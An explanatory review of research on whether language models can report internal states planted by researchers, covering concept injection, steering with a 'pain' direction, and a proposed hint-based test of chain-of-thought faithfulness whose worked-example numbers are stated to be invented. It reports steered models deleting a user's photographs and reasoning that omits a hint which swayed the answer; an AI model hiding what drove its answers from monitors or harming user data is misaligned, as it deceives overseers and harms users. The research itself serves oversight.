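Researchers can't check a model's claims about sentience, but they can check its reports of a state they created. If they add the activation pattern for "bread" to a model and ask whether it notices an injected thought and what it is about, they know the right answers are "yes" and "bread". But the state is artificial, since nothing in training changes a model's activations from outside. A model could therefore fail this test and still report its ordinary states well, or pass it by noticing only that something is odd.

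### Concept injection

The best-known version of this test comes from Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who ran it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The next step was to add this vector, at a chosen strength α, to the activations at the same layer:

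v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

new h = h + α · v(bread)

The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials. It was then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model answered.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses Lindsey's four conditions for introspection. The hardest to test is that a report must come from a representation of the state itself. Injecting a vector for "love" could make a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" even if it had registered nothing about its own state. Answering whether it notices an injected thought requires a further step, since a vector for "love" has no obvious link to the word "yes". Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only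 if the model said it noticed a thought before naming it, and named it correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials with the injection at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and at the most effective strength. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

To check whether injections just make models say "yes" more often, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise. A vector might also make a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought may be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the model still reported an injection in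 9 of 50 trials. The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When the question was only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word, the models called it an accident less often, and some made up a reason for having said it. Adding the vector after the word didn't have this effect. The models therefore seem to check an earlier state when deciding whether they meant to say a word.

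### Tampering with activations and tampering with text

A model that answers "yes" may have detected something abnormal in its activations, or only something abnormal about the situation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and added sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt.

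When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B performed like Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also labelled the altered prompts as injected thoughts. That alone doesn't discredit their reports, because they had no better option. Singh and colleagues then added the option of a manipulated prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", Gemma mostly chose "nothing", and neither could reliably distinguish the two kinds of tampering.

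The injection layer used for Llama weakens the comparison with Claude. The researchers searched for the layer at which each model was most often right, and for Llama this was layer 2 of 80. Activations that early still mostly encode the input, so an injection there may be quite similar to a change in the text. Lindsey's injections worked best at much later layers. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, so they could distinguish the injected concept from the text at least some of the time.

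Models that read images make a related mistake. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a real picture in the prompt suppressed correct reports of an injected concept, and the model often described the concept as something visible in the picture. Replacing the picture's activations by layer 15 with those of a plain grey image restored the correct reports.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

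Lindsey scored noticing an injection and naming the concept together. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored them separately in two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The percentages below are for the best layer in each case and exclude incoherent answers.

| Model | Said it detected a thought | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
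| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words, not words related to the concept the researchers had injected. Partial access to that concept should have produced related guesses, such as "ocean" for "river".

Three further results suggest that detection and identification depend on different processes. Making the model say the concept word before the trial improved identification more than detection. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model answered, Qwen detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Right guesses also came later than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer and right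 ones about 43 words in. The model seems to detect a disturbance first, while the continuing injection gradually pushes it towards the right word.

This is a reason to be cautious about tests that supply the model's "yes" for it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), for example, injected a concept through the J-space and began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought. The experiment could therefore show only whether the model could identify the concept, not whether it could detect that one had been injected.

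Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that a lack of false alarms on trials without an injection isn't enough to validate a model's self-reports. At one of the best settings, an injection led Qwen to say on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their case on layers where Qwen reported an injection in itself clearly more often than it made these false claims.

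The effect is also fragile. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes a search of the same Llama model, across layers and strengths, that found no case meeting Lindsey's strict standard. Lederman and Mahowald's grader was lenient about what counted as the right concept, which may explain some of the difference.

### Raised entropy as an explanation

A large added vector may simply make a model's output probabilities more even, raising their entropy, so that a model that would almost always answer "no" sometimes answers "yes", whatever the question. Because the vector is still active as the model continues, the model would then name the concept. *Introspection or entropy?* tested this explanation on 14 open-weight models.

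The analysis compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before they become probabilities, because counting answers can hide a large change. If the score for "yes" starts 10 below the score for "no", raising it by 4 takes the probability of "yes" from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which would rarely change the answer. If it starts only 2 below, the same rise takes the probability from 12% to 88%. Lindsey's control questions had obvious answers, so they could have missed a general shift toward "yes".

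On average, injections raised the score for "yes" about as much on questions like "Is the Earth flat?" as on the question about injected thoughts. However, two models shifted much more on the question about injected thoughts, and two shifted much less. In a second test, the researcher asked about one concept, such as "oceans", and injected either that concept or an unrelated one. No model said "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

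A third test used questions whose obvious answer was "yes". Injections pushed several models' scores towards "no", which would not be expected if their only effect were to make "yes" more likely. Individual models varied a lot, but across questions the strongest preferences for either "yes" or "no" tended to shrink most.

Shrinking the model's preference for "no" can't by itself make "yes" the more likely answer. In the hand-picked examples Lindsey illustrates, the model always chose its most likely next word and still reported the injection. The 20% rate comes from trials where the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, so the entropy explanation could account for more of that result.

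In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by injecting a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and switching the injection off before the model answers, so the injection can't supply the word directly. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied the injection, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. The model's answers also carried up to 1.36 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected; perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection's after-effects could still make the word more likely without the model recognising anything about its own state.

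Giving this model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A lower criterion for answering "yes" could produce the same numbers even if the information gave the model no new ability. If false alarms started near zero, an observer with a constant sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 would show almost exactly this change just by lowering its criterion.

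*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that detection emerges from post-training and can't be explained by one simple bias. Singh and colleagues point out that one learned vector in that study raised detection reports by about 75% on new concepts without changing most of the underlying computation. They take this as evidence that post-training also sets a criterion for reporting.

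### Better access than an outsider has

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that writes wild, disjointed text and concludes that its settings make it choose words more randomly may be right, but this doesn't count as introspection under their definition, because any reader could draw the same conclusion from the text.

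Singh and colleagues applied a similar standard to experiments in which models learn to predict labels based on their own activations. A researcher labels sentences by how strongly they activate some direction, shows the model some of these examples, and asks it to label new sentences. Models can do this, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input did about as well. When the researchers trained the direction on shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences, the models scored close to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

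An injected concept passes this test by construction, since an outsider who sees only the prompt can't know about it. Singh and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, because everything a model does depends on its activations, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They want evidence of a separate process that monitors the one doing the task, which the model's answers alone can't provide. A model could give useful warnings about its own state without meeting this demanding standard.

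### A planted pain state that models do not report

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models report a planted state that seriously affects what they do. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B and to Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. Ferrara also ran the Qwen models with an adapter, a small add-on that the earlier researchers had trained to stop models from automatically denying feelings.

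Each model did 120 neutral tasks with the direction added at every token. In a new turn, it had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The comparison conditions rule out several simpler explanations of a correct report:

- In sham runs, Ferrara added nothing, which gives the rate of false alarms.
- In other runs, Ferrara added random directions, scaled to disturb the model's output as much as the pain direction did.
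- In text-only runs, the model saw the same conversation, including the answer it had written under the pain direction, but with nothing added to its activations. Any report of pain then had to come from the text.

The last condition applies the argument about privileged access, since a genuine report of the state should be more accurate than what the model can infer from its own words. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were tested with three wordings of the question at four strengths, which gave 36 sets of 120 trials. In 35 of those sets, the model never named pain. In the other, Llama named it 4 times with the direction added and 3 times from the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter model never named pain in 2,880 trials, with or without the adapter. At the highest strength, Llama reported some change in 8 of 120 trials where it reported none from the text alone. This was the only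 sign of detection, and with so many comparisons it could be chance.

In these runs, the direction was no longer acting directly on the model while it wrote its report, so Ferrara repeated the experiment with the direction applied throughout. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it treated as someone else's. The direction was affecting everything the model wrote. For sadness and fear, models did name the emotion more often in themselves than in the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons.

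An unmodified model read the answers written under the strongest pain direction and recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. The answers therefore often showed signs of pain that the models writing them didn't report.

Information about the state was still present when the models answered. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% in the text-only runs. Ferrara also trained the models to report the state, using conversations whose text was the same in every condition. The models then named the state correctly on every new task, so the question and answer options did allow a correct report.

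This training may have created an ability rather than uncovered one. When Ferrara trained models on six directions and tested them on five others with the same question, Llama correctly named none of the new ones and Qwen correctly named at most 6%. Both often called sadness "pain", the closest state they had learned to name.

### What the pain direction does to behaviour

In the original study, models chose between two buttons. In one version, the first button deleted the user's photographs and the second turned on a desk lamp. Ferrara repeated this with the Qwen models, and the table shows how often they deleted the photographs.

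| Model | Nothing added | Pain | Sadness | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7% | 44.3% | 19.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with adapter | 1.7% | 29.5% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with adapter | 0.0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 7.7% |

The effect is less specific to pain when the other button does nothing. In a version where the prompt said the harmful button would relieve the model's pain, the 32-billion-parameter model without the adapter deleted the user's files in 38.4% of trials under the pain direction and 52.0% under sadness. Under the pain direction, the model was also much more likely to delete the files when the prompt described the harmful button first (67.3% of trials) than when it described it second (9.4%).

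Ferrara also asked for reports after these choices. The larger model without the adapter reported no pain or other change in any of 1,212 trials under the pain direction. After a harmful choice, the smaller model correctly named pain in 15.2% of cases from the transcript alone, but in only 5.8% when Ferrara added the direction again.

Ferrara knew which vector each model received, but not what it represented in the model. When Llama completed sentences with the pain direction applied, it produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" and never words for physical pain, so "pain" may have been the wrong label to expect. A wrong label doesn't explain why the models so rarely reported any change at all. The direction seems to track more than the topic of pain, since it responded about twice as strongly to first-person descriptions as to third-person ones.

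These are fairly small models, and Ferrara leaves open whether larger ones would do better. The result fits Ferrara's earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), in which eight open-weight models failed to report other changes to their activations that a probe could decode.

### Whether a report and a decision share a computation

Researchers can also plant a state through training, which is closer to how a model acquires its ordinary preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the training rewarded whichever option had the higher total:

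U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minimumᵢ) / (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of an attribute, such as a washing machine's noise, and pᵢ is the character's weight for it. If a character has a weight of −100 for noise and −20 for price, the model should usually choose a quiet machine even if it is expensive. The model saw only the choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights it used.

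After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the model had received no training in self-report.

The researchers then looked for a sign of accurate self-report inside the model. They added a small adapter for one new character to each of the two versions and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the model reports the preference it uses, the same parts should matter for both. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 would mean identical, averaged 0.34 in 32 accurate adapters and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate adapters, but on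 layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced behaviour on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same effect. This is better evidence of a shared computation than the similarity scores alone.

This test doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could apply to claims that nobody can check. But all the accurate adapters were built on the version with more training, so the main comparison may also reflect other effects of that training. The two groups' scores also overlap, and the method can't yet reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports the right weights without drawing on the preferences behind its choices.

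## A combined design for testing chain-of-thought faithfulness

Adding a hint to the prompt is a more natural intervention than altering a model's activations, and researchers still know exactly what they added. Researchers could use such a hint to test whether it can lead a model to an answer without appearing in the written reasoning. The experiment described here is an illustration that nobody has run in this form. Most of its parts come from real studies, but the results in its worked example are invented.

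### Six conditions

The model gets multiple-choice questions with options numbered 1 to 4, such as which of tin, lead, zinc and aluminium melts at the lowest temperature. Half the prompts add a hint, such as "I think it's option 3". The researchers draw the number at random, so it is usually wrong, as it is here. Prompts with and without a hint each appear in three output conditions:

- **Reasoning with a question:** The prompt warns the model that it will later have to say whether anyone suggested an answer and whether it relied on the suggestion.
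- **Ordinary reasoning:** The model reasons in writing and then answers.
- **Direct answer:** The model answers without written reasoning.

The warning has to come first, because a question asked afterwards can't change activations that the model has already computed. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) asked afterwards, and if a model then said it had seen a hint that it had left out of its reasoning, counted this as deliberate omission. That seems too strong, since the hint is still in the conversation and the model may notice it only when asked.

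Accuracy without a hint should be the same in all three conditions. The researchers would pick questions that the model gets right about equally often in each, then measure everything on fresh runs, because some questions will have been selected by luck. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) used a similar restriction, keeping questions that Tulu-3-8B answered correctly both with and without reasoning. On knowledge questions, a hint overturned 92% of its direct answers and 64% of its reasoned ones. On arithmetic, the figures were 84% and 10%. Knowledge questions suit this experiment better because they would provide more reasoned answers that a hint has changed.

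These averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) sorts answers into four types, including those that follow a cue only without reasoning and those that follow it only with reasoning.

### Reading the hint before an unrelated word

In every condition, the model has to copy the sentence "The train leaves at noon" just before it answers. The researchers read its activations at the word "at". The next word is always "noon", so a probe that finds the hint there can't be detecting the word the model is about to write.

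After the sentence, a program inserts a random code, such as K for option 1 and P for option 2, and the model answers with one of these letters. The model can't prepare the letter before the code appears, just as people couldn't prepare a hand movement when they learned which hand to use only after seeing the dots.

A single reading might be taken at the wrong time. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined reasoning that followed a misleading cue without mentioning it. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through the reasoning when the cue supplied false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it only named an answer. The study had no matching runs without a cue, so the later rise may only show when the model normally settles on an answer. The combined design includes such runs, and researchers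 could take extra readings during the reasoning.

### Why the experimenter should fix the labels

The probe learns to predict the number in the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained a probe like this on activations taken at the end of reasoning that didn't mention the hint. It identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy stayed high when the model's answer went against the hint. Accuracy was lower in Llama 3.1 8B, though well above chance.

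If researchers train the probe on whether the model followed the hint, the labels come from the model's answers, which are reports. The probe could learn to detect that the model is going to choose option 3, whatever the reason. It would then flag runs where the model chose option 3 on its own and miss runs where it represented the hint but rejected it. Human no-report experiments have the same problem when researchers validate eye movements against what people say. Answer labels are fine when the aim is to predict answers, as it was for Boppana and colleagues.

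Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to separate cases where the model switched to the hinted option from cases where it would have chosen that option anyway. These probes did better than a language model that read the reasoning. The labels again came from the model's answers with and without the hint. If the model is usually right without a hint, most of the answers it would have given anyway are correct, and most of the answers it switched to are wrong. A probe could therefore do well by detecting wrong answers rather than the hint's influence.

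Labels set by the experimenter can also mislead a probe if they always match the answer in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to tell an "ally" the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and to tell a "rival" the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. When tested on rivals, it had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples. For the same reason, the hint probe's training data must include runs in which the model rejects the hint.

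The researchers should train one probe on runs from all three conditions and not retrain it for each condition. In one of Jayabahu's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe retrained for a new prompt had an AUC of 0.080, while one kept unchanged from an earlier prompt had an AUC of 0.986 on the same cases.

The researchers test the probe in two ways, both using runs without a hint. First, they still draw a number but don't show it to the model, and the probe should match it only 25% of the time. Second, they add a weak version of the average hint signal to some of these runs to check that the probe can detect it.

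### Swapping the hint inside the model

To test whether the model uses the hint to choose its answers, the researchers swap the internal signals for "option 3" and "option 2" at every position after the hint, without changing the prompt. If the model does use the hint, its answers should shift to option 2. Other changes could mean that the swap damaged the model's processing.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) set this standard for written reasoning steps. Qwen3-4B had to follow chains of facts about invented names. The researchers replaced its activations at a written step with activations from a run in which that step named something else. The final answer changed to the predicted one 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. Editing the text of the step produced the predicted answer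 88.2% of the time, and they conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. But replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so part of the difference may arise because swapping activations doesn't always change the answer, even at the original fact.

Gupta and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In three models, restoring eight heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The models answered directly, so other heads may matter when a model reasons first.

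### A worked example

Suppose the researchers do 1,000 runs with a wrong hint and 1,000 without a hint in each output condition, and get these invented results:

| Measure | Reasoning with a question | Ordinary reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Chose the hinted option, no hint shown | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Chose the hinted option, hint shown | 28% | 40% | 60% |
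| Hint effect | 24 points | 36 points | 56 points |
| Probe accuracy (chance is 25%) | 94% | 85% | 86% |
| Hinted answers whose reasoning admits relying on the hint | 80% | 25% | No reasoning |
| Chose the new option after a swap (4% before) | 20% | 30% | 46% |

The hint effect is the difference between the two rows above it. With ordinary reasoning, the hint changed the answer in at least 360 of the 1,000 runs. The model gave the hinted answer in 400 runs, and in 100 of those its reasoning included an admission of relying on the hint. So in at least 260 runs, the hint changed the answer and the reasoning included no such admission. The number could be as high as 300, the total number of hinted answers without an admission.

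Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, use a formula that gives the higher figure:

unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

Here that is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, which includes answers the model would have given anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue. Young instead counted a hint as influential if the model gave another answer in one run without the hint and the hinted answer in one run with it. With the invented numbers, a hint that did nothing would still seem influential in almost 4% of these pairs of runs.

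When the prompt warns the model that it will be asked about the hint, the same calculation gives only 16 to 56 runs in which the hint influenced the answer and the model did not disclose it. A researcher who tested only this condition would conclude that the model nearly always discloses hints. The warning also reduces the hint's effect from 36 points to 24, so it changes the model's answers as well as its reasoning.

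The admission rate depends on who judges the reasoning. Gema and colleagues count only a stated decision to follow the cue, not a mere mention. Two judge models agreed on this substantially but not perfectly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that only 36% of the mentions their judge flagged were real, and that it caught only 31% of the real ones. The total would still be nearly right, since the true number of mentions would be 0.36 / 0.31, or about 1.16, times the number flagged. But most of the flagged runs would contain no real mention, and most runs with a real mention would be labeled "silent", which matters if researchers study the silent runs separately.

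Suppose the probe's 85% accuracy with ordinary reasoning hardly changes when the model rejects the hint. The probe can then decode the hint whether or not the model follows it, so its accuracy can't show which answers depended on the hint. The swap is more informative. Suppose it raises the share of answers that choose option 2 from 4% to 30%, while rewriting the hint to say "option 2" raises it to 40%. The swap reproduces 26 of the 36 points, or 72% of the hint's effect. If a similar swap in a random direction raises the share to only 5%, damage from the intervention is unlikely to explain the result.

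The researchers also need to know whether the swap changes answers when the reasoning doesn't mention relying on a hint. If the reasoning mentions this for 75 of the 300 answers that choose option 2, at least 300 − 40 − 75 = 185 of the others depended on the swap.

### Influence that passes through the reasoning

A hint can influence an answer through the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. It might lead the model to write a bad argument for zinc, for example, and the model might then rely on that argument. Zaman and Srivastava separate this route from the direct one by mixing prompts and reasoning from different runs. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

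direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

effect through reasoning = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

"Original" means from a run without the hint. Suppose p is 4% with the original prompt and reasoning, 10% when only the prompt has the hint, and 30% when only the reasoning comes from a hinted run. The direct effect is then 6 points and the effect through reasoning is 26 points. They needn't add up to the total effect of 36 points, because the hint may have a larger effect when it is in the prompt and has also shaped the reasoning.

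In real models, Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints often worked partly through the text. The direct effect was generally larger when the question's metadata gave the answer away, and the effect through the reasoning was generally larger when black squares marked the answer. They argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Someone checking the reasoning could at least spot a bad argument for zinc, but there may be nothing to spot if the hint bypasses the text.

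They also found that on about 90% of questions, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's hint in at least one of 16 attempts. This supports their view that a single omission proves little, but a monitor usually has only one attempt to read.

The probe needs a similar check, because it may be detecting the hint's influence on the written reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) removed the hint from the context before reading the activations. If the probe in the combined design still found the hinted option with the hint removed, the written reasoning must have revealed it.

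### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | Results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hint absent | No hint effect. The probe is at chance but finds the planted signal. | There is no sign of the hint in the form and place tested. |
| Represented but unused | No hint effect. The probe finds the hint, but swapping it doesn't change the answer. | The model carries the hint, but this answer doesn't seem to depend on it. |
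| Used and stated | There is a hint effect, the swap moves answers as predicted, and the reasoning admits the influence. | The reasoning discloses the hint, though other parts of it may be false. |
| Used and unstated | There is a hint effect and the swap moves answers as predicted, but the reasoning doesn't admit the influence. | The reasoning omits something that affected the answer. This doesn't show an intention to hide it. |
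| Unclear | There is a hint effect, but the probe or the swap fails. | The hint matters, but the method missed how the model represents or uses it. |

"Represented but unused" also requires evidence that the swap works on other questions.

These conclusions apply to groups of runs. In the worked example, at least 360 of the 400 hinted answers depended on the hint, but it is impossible to tell which ones. A model may also disclose hints on some questions and omit them on others, and a result for one kind of hint may not hold for another. All 15 models that Gema and colleagues tested disclosed following a user's preference less often in their reasoning when the preference came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message.

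### Where the human analogy breaks

The hint differs between conditions, as the display did in older masking experiments, whereas the images in binocular rivalry stay the same. Researchers could instead repeat one hinted prompt and compare runs that follow the hint with runs that don't. But until the model writes its first word, every run of the same prompt has essentially the same activations. A probe applied before the reasoning can therefore learn which prompts tend to sway a model, but not which runs of one prompt will follow the hint. Before the reasoning began, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted switched answers with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, which must come from differences between prompts.

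The hint is also perfectly legible, so the experiment has no counterpart to a face shown so faintly that a person sees it on half the trials. The probe's label records what was in the prompt, not whether the model "noticed" it.

This design has no exact equivalent of a human no-report condition, in which a person can watch a screen and do nothing, because a model always emits tokens. The direct-answer condition removes the reasoning but still requires an answer, and copying a sentence about a train is another task.

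A person can see a stimulus without pressing a key to report it, but removing a model's written reasoning can change how the model reaches its answer, even if accuracy stays the same.

Changing the question changes the task for both people and models. *The No-Report Paradigm* warns that people with nothing to report may start daydreaming. A model won't get bored, but warning it about hints puts the idea of a hint into its activations. Higher probe accuracy in that condition might therefore come from the warning, so it wouldn't show that a weaker version of the same state goes unreported during ordinary reasoning.

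In other ways, models are much better subjects. Researchers can record every activation and restart a run from any word. They can also ask one copy of the model about the hint while another continues without the question, so the report can't disturb the run they are studying.

The replay can be nearly exact. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* replayed runs of Qwen3.5-4B without changing anything, and the model named the same candidate next 99.75% of the time. But a precisely altered state can still be unnatural. After a swap, the prompt still reads "option 3" while the activations indicate option 2, a conflict that may never occur in ordinary use.
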